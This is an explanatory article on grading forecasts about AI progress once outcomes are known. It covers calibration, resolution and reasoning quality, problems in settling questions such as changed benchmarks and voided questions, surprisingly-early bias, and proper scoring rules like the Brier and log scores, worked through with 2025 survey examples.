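# Grading AI forecasts once the outcomes are known: calibration, resolution and reasoning quality

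## What is graded when an AI forecast comes due

Grading an AI forecast means comparing a prediction about artificial intelligence with what had happened by the date it specified, and judging how good the prediction was. The methods come largely from weather forecasting and from research on political and economic prediction, where people have scored probabilities for decades. The practice is newer in AI, where many older predictions were too vague to check. Forecasting tournaments and yearly surveys have since produced questions with exact wording, stated probabilities and outcomes that are now known.

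OpenAI rates its own models for how much they could help someone trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One question in a survey about 2025 was how likely this rating was to rise from "medium" to "high", and the median answer was 30%. The rating did rise, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the survey results by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

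The event happened by the definition the organisers had set, which depended on how a company classified its own product. They had not asked respondents whether a novice could really build a weapon with the model's help.

It is harder to say whether 30% was a good probability. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so one occurrence does not show that the forecast was wrong. Someone who said 60% scores better on this question, but a difference in scores is evidence of skill only when added up over many questions.

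A grader can also ask whether the argument was sound. Under OpenAI's definition, a model rated "high" if it either helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training meaningfully better help in creating a threat at all. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to devise novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But to justify a low probability, they also needed to argue that models would not help novices much, and they were wrong about that. If a rationale (the written explanation that accompanies a forecast) dealt only with novel threats, a careful reader could have seen the gap at the start of the year, before the outcome was known.

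Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare. Reasoning quality is how well the forecaster used the information available at the time to make the forecast, regardless of the outcome.

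"Resolution" has an unrelated meaning on forecasting platforms, where a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known and the "resolution criteria" are the written conditions that decide the outcome. The "Resolution" column in Epoch AI's tables has this meaning. From here on, "resolution" has only its statistical meaning, a "settled question" is one whose outcome is known, and its "settlement rules" are the conditions that decide the outcome.

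In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because wet and dry days get the same forecast. Graders also have to read the rationale to find out whether the forecaster studied the pressure charts or just looked up the yearly average.

### The forms a forecast takes

The simplest AI forecast is a flat claim, such as "AI will do X by 2027." A grader can only mark it true or false. Its calibration cannot be measured, because calibration compares probabilities with frequencies and the claim gives no probability. A grader could read it as a probability of 100%, but few forecasters mean that, and some scoring rules give an infinitely bad score for a single miss at 100%. Counting hits does not help much either, because six out of ten is a good record on long shots and a poor one on near-certainties.

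The yearly State of AI Report grades its own predictions with labels such as "Hit" and "Partial" but gives no probabilities. It predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. According to the entry on the outcome, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a web development leaderboard but did not achieve overall supremacy. This grading is conscientious, but without a probability it doesn't show how surprising the outcome should be.

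A yes/no probability, like the 30% above, can be graded in much more detail. Each settled question yields a score, and with enough settled questions a grader can estimate calibration and resolution separately.

Other forecasts are about a quantity, which in AI is very often a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare systems. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 software problems from real projects, and a system's score is the share it solves.

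Question writers like benchmarks because a published score settles the question. But leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that scores bunch near the top, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and reviewed by human researchers. A benchmark may therefore stop being useful before a five-year question comes due. A good grade on a benchmark question also reflects only how well the forecast predicted the score, which may differ from how well AI does real work. The tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, are "clean" and give quick feedback, as Epoch AI points out, and real AI research is seldom like that.

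If the forecaster gives only a best guess for a quantity, the grader can measure its distance from the truth. If the guess is a median, the grader can also check whether about half of all outcomes land above the forecasts. In the 2025 survey, the outcome was above the respondents' median on five of the seven questions about quantities. Seven tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 45% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the respondents were too cautious. A range with a stated probability is more informative. An 80% range should contain the truth four times in five, and its width shows how much the forecaster claimed to know.

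Forecasts about *when* something will happen can take the form of a distribution over dates. One question about large language models (LLMs) on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* The combined forecast of fifteen people put a quarter of the probability before 21 June 2025, half before 21 November 2025, three quarters before late August 2026, and 7.1% after the start of 2030. Such a forecast gives a yes/no probability for every deadline, so a grader can start before the event has occurred. If the early dates pass without the event, a forecaster who put nearly all the probability on them is already doing badly, long before the question closes.

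The same olympiad produced one of the larger surprises of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people picked for high accuracy in earlier tournaments) forecast threats to humanity. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced in July 2025 that an experimental Google DeepMind model had scored 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal result. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The olympiad's graders confirmed the solutions but did not examine the system that produced them, and the model was not yet publicly available. The result therefore counted in the tournament but did not, that day, settle the Metaculus question about a publicly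 available model.

The last form is the narrative scenario, which describes a connected sequence of events. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, in which the automation of AI research sets off a surge in capabilities. No detailed scenario comes true in every particular, so marking the whole thing false is uninformative. A grader has to mark each claim separately, or check whether events are following the described order and pace. Because the claims depend on each other, one late early step may delay ten later ones, and counting eleven independent errors would overstate the failure. Calibration again can't be measured unless the author attached probabilities.

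### What the grades are for

Someone deciding which forecaster to trust needs to compare forecasters on the same questions, or the one with the easier questions will look better. It also helps to compare them with a simple rule such as "nothing changes". The grade must also bear on the questions that person cares about. This is an obstacle in AI, where people mostly want advice about the distant future but the settled questions are about the recent past. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

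Forecasters who want to correct themselves need to know the direction of their errors on each topic more than they need a ranking. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the pooled forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern. A single average score would hide these differences. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, says it found registering its own forecasts in advance useful.

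Revising a model of AI progress is harder still, because the grader must find out which premise failed, and some premises are never tested. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree by decades about when machines will do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI cites the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. An important part of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks mean. The survey's respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, with no statistically significant difference. But the questions looked only one year ahead and about half were on benchmark scores, so the grades could hardly have shown which group was right.

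### Earlier checks on AI predictions

People have been collecting forecasts of AI for about as long as the field has existed. Attendees at the Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, answered a poll about future progress, and the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed an audience after a lecture for a 1973 paper. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) recount this history and judge that most of the attempts were not very effective. They make an exception for Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their 1995 textbook, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess had an accepted rating scale and thirty years of data, both of which were missing for "machine intelligence", the usual target of the surveys.

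*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to assess the whole record. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. To make the 95 comparable, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor assigned a 50% probability, or the median expert's date when the source was a group. He did not adjust the dates of predictions about somewhat weaker or stronger AI.

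Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about AI predictions. The first is that predictors place the arrival of AI near the end of their own lives. The data gave this little support. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the end of that lifespan. The second belief, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. AI was predicted to be 16 to 25 years away in 21 of 62 predictions by people they labelled experts and 13 of 33 by people they labelled non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures.

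The comparison with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data contained no column for expertise. What Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read as one was a label for the *method* behind a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of its eight possible values. An expert who built a model landed among the non-experts, and a journalist who relied on experts could land among the experts. Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was in error, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by occupation, which Grace published with the correction:

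| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the groups do look different, contrary to the original headline. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away still appears in every group except "others".

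Even without the spreadsheet error, Armstrong and Sotala could not have graded accuracy in the sense used here. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction that had come due had failed, and the other eighty were still open. With no successes to compare with the failures, nobody could tell whether one group was better than another at picking dates. They had also reduced each prediction to a single year, which discarded whatever the predictors had conveyed about their uncertainty, so they could not grade calibration either. The predictions are still evidence about how people choose dates. They disagree widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts, so many of them must be far off, whichever turn out to be right. AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction on its site, takes the milder view that AI predictions are probably less reliable than many other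 kinds, but still potentially fairly informative.

Checking forecasts has since become a research aim of its own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a panel of specialists rate research topics in AI forecasting, and the validation of forecasts, including sets that are only partly settled, was among the highest priorities. Tournaments and surveys with written settlement rules help meet that need, but outcomes accumulate slowly. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues still listed the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 2022 tournament, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and only some of those 38 were about AI. The next batch comes due in 2030.

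## Settling what was predicted and what happened

Before scoring a set of AI forecasts, someone has to decide which predictions belong in the set, what each one meant and whether it came true. Any of these seemingly clerical decisions can turn a good record into a bad one.

### Collecting the predictions

Complete sets of predictions are the easiest to grade fairly. Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades all of them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Because the full list is public, readers can also exclude the partial hits, which gives 59%.

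Nobody has a complete list of what people say about AI in interviews and on social media. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly round-up of such remarks, uses what she calls a convenience sample, meaning predictions that were easy to find. She graded twelve predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partially correct, and ten were false to some degree, mostly because they overestimated AI. Taylor warns of a selection effect, because people who make notable short-term predictions about AI are more likely to expect it to be impressive soon.

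The warning matters because in the AI Digest survey about 2025, where respondents all answered the same questions, the median forecast was more often too low than too high. This doesn't conflict with Taylor's result, because Taylor's sample can be used to study people who make bold claims in public, but not to determine whether forecasters in general expect too much of AI.

Choosing questions after the outcome is known creates a further distortion. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines question sets used to test how well language models forecast. Some researchers had generated their questions from old news stories. Journalists mostly write about things that happened, and rarely about dull things that predictably didn't. One such dataset included the question of whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a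 Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that dataset has the same problem, though they admit the judgement is subjective.

A human grader working from memory is likely to make a similar mistake, because a prediction comes to mind most easily when something like it has just happened. The grader can avoid this by listing the predictions before the outcomes are known. Most of Taylor's round-up is such a list, recording predictions made in 2025 about 2026 and later years.

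### Fixing the claim

In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." Taylor graded this "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make it difficult to evaluate. A model that wins gold at the maths olympiad is smarter than almost everyone by one measure, and Musk didn't say which measure he meant. A fair grader of such a claim writes down the plausible readings, preferably before checking the outcome, and grades each one. If the claim fails on every reading, the grader can safely mark it false. If the verdict depends on the reading, the grader should record the claim as too vague to settle.

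"Probably" makes the miss less serious, but a grader can only guess by how much. Only one of the twelve predictions came with a probability. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. Musk's next prediction was easier to grade because it had a definition, a deadline at the end of 2026 and something close to a probability. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and would otherwise arrive the next year "for sure".

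Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this "false in the relevant sense" and said the number of lines was not a relevant metric. Lines are a poor measure of programming work, but counting them is a natural reading of "90 percent of the code", and the quoted prediction doesn't specify whose code. Choosing the measure after the outcome is known can determine the verdict, so it would be better to publish separate verdicts for lines and for work.

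Dates need less interpretation. A forecaster who posts as teortaxesTex said that models at the level of OpenAI's o3 could fit into 256 gigabytes of memory by the third quarter of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores in the fourth quarter. Taylor judged the prediction "False, but close". The missed deadline determines the score, but the short delay is also worth recording because it helps anyone revising a timeline.

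Even professional question writers can misreport what forecasters were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one result as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what *share of panelists* would choose "rapid" as the best description. Someone might be sure that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed out the error.

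Written settlement rules prevent many of these arguments if they define the words that could be disputed. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the date approached, it was unclear what counted as selling regularly, or even as a restaurant, so an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus compares its settlement rules to a legal contract and follows the written text wherever it can. It also demands stronger evidence from people who complain about unclear wording only after a question has closed, which is sensible because forecasters who have lost have a motive to find ambiguities.

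A question's resolution rules must allow it to resolve either yes or no. If the question is whether any lab has secretly trained a certain kind of system, a leak could resolve it as yes, but it is hard to imagine what evidence could resolve it as no. Metaculus may annul such questions, because the only realistic outcomes are "yes" and "void", and forecasters can improve their scores by leaning towards yes.

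### Choosing a version of the forecast

Many forecasters revise their probabilities as news arrives, so the grader has to choose which version to score. Scoring the last one rewards people for following the news until just before the outcome is known. Charles Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* uses the combined forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer has become obvious. Other cut-offs are defensible, but the grader should pick one in advance and use it for every question.

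The 2025 survey shows how much this can matter. It opened shortly before OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey organisers' May 2025 update, this score was already above the median that earlier respondents had predicted for the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts the median of people who answered after the announcement about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% was close to the outcome of 40.7% because it pooled a group that guessed too low with one that guessed too high.

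Rankings have the same problem. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st among all 413 forecasters but 8th among the 138 who answered before o3. The second ranking is fairer to him, since it compares him with people who had roughly the same information.

### When the measure changes

Even a well-worded question can be hard to settle. Questions about AI often depend on a number that another organisation publishes, and it may revise the number, change the test or stop publishing.

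OSWorld is a benchmark of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Epoch AI first gave the best score at the end of 2025 as 66.3%, then changed it to 72.6% after publishing its review. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13. Manifold's betting question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* was settled using AI Digest's figure, and the 70% to 80% band won. At 66.3%, the band below would have won. A fair grader accepts a correction if the higher score existed by the deadline, ignores any score achieved later, and publishes the old figure next to the new one. Metaculus likewise reopens a verdict that was wrong on the evidence available at the time.

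The tasks also changed. Greg Burnham, whom Epoch AI quotes, points out that an update in July replaced or altered most of them, that a tenth of the instructions have changed since, and that another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. Graders can still settle the question, because it was about the best score on OSWorld, regardless of which tasks OSWorld contained by then. But the scores of 24.5% and 72.6% come from partly different tests, so a grader shouldn't treat the whole rise as progress.

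FrontierMath had a different mismatch, because the starting figure given to forecasters came from OpenAI's own evaluation and the final one came from Epoch AI, whose figures are often lower. For o3, Epoch AI's highest figure was 18.7%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The outcome for 2025 should stay at 40.7%, because forecasters were predicting a score on the original problems, including their errors. A grader who wants to know whether forecasters understood AI's mathematical ability can rescore the models on the corrected problems, but should report that result separately. For questions that are still open, the organisers should say which version counts before anyone sees the new scores.

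A test result also depends on the harness, the software around a model that gives it the tasks and manages its memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A question about whether any model would pass 90% could settle either way, depending on the harness.

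If the rules specify a harness, the grader uses it. Manifald's OSWorld question counted the best score "across any method", within realistic limits on deployment, and under a rule like that, the 99.9% score would probably count. If the question writer gave forecasters an earlier score from the standard harness as a starting point, 62.7% is the comparable result, and the foundation also treats it as the like-for-like figure. If the rules don't indicate which score to use and the two scores would resolve the question differently, the grader should void the question and report both scores.

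The hardest questions to settle in the survey were about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would rate any model "high" for persuasion by the end of 2025. Metaculus forecasters gave 15% on a copy of the question, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies, including limits on political campaigning.

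The organisers voided the persuasion question. It could be read literally and settled as "no", since a company that has stopped rating persuasion can't report a high rating, but nearly everyone who answered had assumed that the ratings would continue. Metaculus scores neither "ambiguous" questions, where it is unclear what happened, nor "annulled" ones, where the facts are clear but the question rested on an assumption that failed. The persuasion question is of the second kind, so whether 40% or 15% was the better forecast will remain unknown.

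The same overhaul changed how OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In May 2025 the organisers wrote in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* that they would not be able to settle the question about those risks either. They later settled it "yes", which gave the median forecast of 30% a poor score.

There is a reasonable case for treating the two questions differently, because persuasion had no successor in the framework, while the other category had a close one, for biological and chemical capabilities, with its own "high" threshold. Metaculus also replaces a defunct source with a working equivalent where it can. But its *Question Checklist* separates questions about what is true from questions about what a particular source will do, and this question was of the second kind because it concerned OpenAI's own rating. The substitute was also narrower than the original.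 A grader who makes such a swap should announce it before anyone knows the substitute's result.

The published results should list void questions, with the reason each was voided. If the results omit them, readers can't tell whether the grader mostly voided questions that the forecasters were about to get wrong.

### Questions that settle early

A question about whether something will happen "by 2030" can settle yes on any day until then, but can settle no only at the deadline. Anyone who grades only the questions settled so far will therefore see too many yeses. Lehmann (2025) shows in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that this makes even perfect forecasts look too low.

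Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty AI developments a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If 50% is exactly right and the arrivals are spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, about ten will happen, or two a year.

| End of | Settled yes | Settled no | Share of settled questions that came out yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 2027 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 2028 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
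| 2029 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| 2030 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and ten of them eventually happen. By the end of 2027, four have happened, and none can be counted as a failure until the deadline. If we score only the resolved questions, the forecaster looks far too cautious. A rival who gave all twenty a 95% chance looks much better until the last day of 2030, when ten of those predictions fail together. A larger sample doesn't help, because two thousand such questions would have produced four hundred yeses and no noes by the end of 2027.

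Two methods avoid this problem. One is to leave a question ungraded until its deadline, even if it has already settled yes. The other, which Lehmann prefers, is to ask for a distribution over dates, giving a probability for the end of each year. In this example the right probability for the end of 2027 was 20%, because two of the five years had passed. All twenty questions can then be graded at that date, with four yeses and sixteen noes, and the forecaster's calibration is perfect.

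Lehmann tested the effect with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. The forecasts looked too low at every checkpoint except the last, when all the deadlines had passed. He then took 2,018 settled yes/no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had settled ahead of a deadline that had not yet passed, but including them raised the frequency of yeses at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is small because so few questions were affected. The bias could be much larger for AI questions with distant deadlines. Metaculus adjusts for it in its public track record.

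Paleka and colleagues suggest including a question only if the grader could already have verified every possible answer. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset they examined, and at least 10% in another, failed this test. One of those questions was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, where a "no" cannot be verified until then. Including such questions has a different effect when the forecaster is a language model, because the model can infer that the answer is yes from the fact that the question has already been settled.

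Dillon encountered the bias in real AI forecasts. Across 41 Metaculus questions about when something in AI would happen, the evidence pointed weakly towards forecasters expecting too much, but the seven questions that had settled suggested the opposite. Six of those seven events came earlier than the forecasters' median date, and five of the six came before the date by which forecasters had given them a 25% chance of happening. Of all 41 events, forecasters had given eleven at least a 25% chance of having happened by the time Dillon checked. Their probabilities implied that about six or more would have happened, but four had.

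Even that result is uncertain, because comments on one question suggest that an event recorded as not having happened may have happened. Many other AI questions were overdue. Their author told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. A grader who uses a platform's data has to find and settle overdue questions, or the set will depend on which ones someone happened to settle.

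LEAP has the same problem with its forecasts for the end of 2026. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute says the 2026 outcome will be at least 33%, so the median forecast of 14% is certain to be too low.

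The forecast missed, though less dramatically than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the score came from only fifteen problems. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The problem set also changes over time, so later models may score lower on newer problems without affecting the outcome.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model stood at 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May,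 three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already above the public's median and not far below the other two. Anyone who answered after that may have known the result, so a grader should separate the early answers from the late ones.

Both questions are about the highest value reached by a deadline, which can rise during the year but can't fall unless someone corrects it. A forecast that was too low can therefore be proved wrong months early, but errors on the high side don't show until 31 December. By October 2026, a reader following the news would think LEAP's experts keep underestimating AI, even if their errors were evenly balanced. That may still be right, and the institute also cites its own 2025 finding that specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks. But readers can't confirm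 it from the 2026 forecasts until the whole batch comes due, including the less newsworthy questions about data-centre capacity and the hiring of junior staff.

### Who gives the verdict

People don't always grade their own forecasts generously, even though they have an interest in the result. Taylor marked her own prediction false and wrote that she had underestimated language models. The State of AI Report marked itself wrong for predicting that early enforcement of the EU's AI Act would be softer than expected, but an outside reader, in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, thought there was a good case for calling that prediction right. Easy predictions raise the hit rate even when every verdict is honest. The same reader agreed with two of the report's hits but called them easy, including one that challengers would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's market position.

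Other self-awarded grades are harder to defend. The State of AI Report predicted that local opposition to data centres would sway certain elections in 2026. It graded this prediction "partial" before the November elections because critics of data centres had won primaries. An independent grader would probably have left the prediction open.

Metaculus lets only its administrators decide how a question resolves, and its guide to *Question Writing* tells question writers not to give that power to themselves or to other members. For especially important questions, Metaculus names a person or small group in advance to decide the outcome.

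The 2025 survey was less strict. Epoch AI wrote its review together with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, whose staff had competed in it. Two of them finished 10th and 16th. Nothing suggests this affected the results, and most of the outcomes were published numbers that left little room for judgement. But the organisers had to use judgement on OpenAI's risk ratings, and an outsider's verdict would carry more weight on such questions. The AI Futures Project also grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*, where far more depends on interpretation.

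LEAP has gone furthest in letting forecasters act as judges. One of its questions is whether, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gives such a majority an 80% chance. A vote can settle the question even though no published statistic measures AGI. But panelists who predicted an early date will have a reason to vote that AGI has arrived. Someone who expects AGI by 2040 may also think that colleagues will take another decade to admit it, so their forecast would depend on their view of the panel as well as their view of AI.

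When a verdict needs judgement, the grader can at least work without knowing who made the forecast or what probability they gave. A second person can grade the same claims separately, and the two can publish the cases where they disagree. For a list as short as Taylor's, this would take an afternoon.

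## Scoring rules for probabilities, ranges and dates

Once a question has a verdict, a grader can score the forecast using a scoring rule, a formula that combines the stated probability with the outcome. The choice of formula matters because some formulas give forecasters a reason to state a probability they don't believe.

Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, described this problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He thought forecasters were tempted into "hedging" or "playing the system" because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score best than to work out the weather. He proposed a score for probabilities, now called the Brier score, that would remove the temptation.

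### The Brier and log scores

Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of one forecast is

(p − y)²

and the Brier score of a whole record is the average over its questions. Lower is better. Certainty in the right answer scores 0, certainty in the wrong answer scores 1, and 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

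Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a rain forecast has one error for "rain" and an equal one for "no rain". His scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the ones used here. The ten rain forecasts in his example score 0.19 on his scale and 0.095 on this one. Anyone comparing published Brier scores should check which version each one uses.

The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

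−ln p if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

Lower scores are again better. A forecast that gives the right answer a probability of 100% scores 0, one that gives it 50% scores 0.693, and one that gives it 0% scores infinity. A forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

Both scores are widely used. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Among tests of language models' forecasting, ForecastBench reports an index based on the Brier score, as Epoch AI explains, while the leaderboard in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* is based on log scores. Metaculus flips the sign of the log score and rescales it, so that on a yes/no question a forecast of 50% earns 0 points and certainty in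 the right answer would earn 100.

### Why an honest probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea.

To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected loss is

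q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2qp + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the reported probability p. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the best one. Exaggerating by ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the average penalty.

For the log score, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected loss is again lowest at p = q.

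Absolute error, the plain distance between p and y, looks just as reasonable but fails the test. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p,

which is a straight line in p. If q is below 50%, the line slopes upwards and the best report is 0%. If q is above 50%, it slopes downwards and the best report is 100%. A forecaster who believes 60% should say 100%.

To illustrate the problem, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The table gives the expected loss for several reported probabilities when the true probability is one in six.

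| Reported probability | Absolute error | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.167 | infinite |
| 5% | 0.200 | 0.153 | 0.542 |
| 16.7% (honest) | 0.278 | 0.139 | 0.451 |
| 30% | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.498 |

Under absolute error, a forecaster who knows that the die is fair does best by calling a six impossible.

The same mistake can do damage with real data. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery examined 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed too closely, with a typical error about 1.55 times their spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by different factors to find the one that scored best. Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41, all of which widened the forecasts.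 Under the linear score, which amounts to absolute error on a yes/no question, the best factor was 0.05, which would have cut the spread of already overconfident forecasts to a twentieth.

Another shortcut is to count a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. This rule is proper, but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 60% expects the same score from saying 95%, so the count doesn't measure how good the probabilities were.

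### Three forecasts from the 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey provides real probabilities to score. It had three questions on whether OpenAI's risk ratings would rise by the end of 2025, apart from the voided question about persuasion. All three ratings rose, and Epoch AI lists the median forecasts.

| Risk area and change in rating | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
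| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| Average | | 0.2575 | 0.715 |
| Saying 50% each time | | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

The medians were on the right side of 50% in two of the three areas, but on both scores they did slightly worse than someone who had said 50% every time.

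This result supports few conclusions. The 30% forecast alone accounts for 63% of the total Brier loss. If all three probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time, and the forecasts would score worse than a constant 50% about 40% of the time. The events probably weren't independent, because one company made all the ratings and revised its framework during the year, so they provide less evidence than three independent events would.

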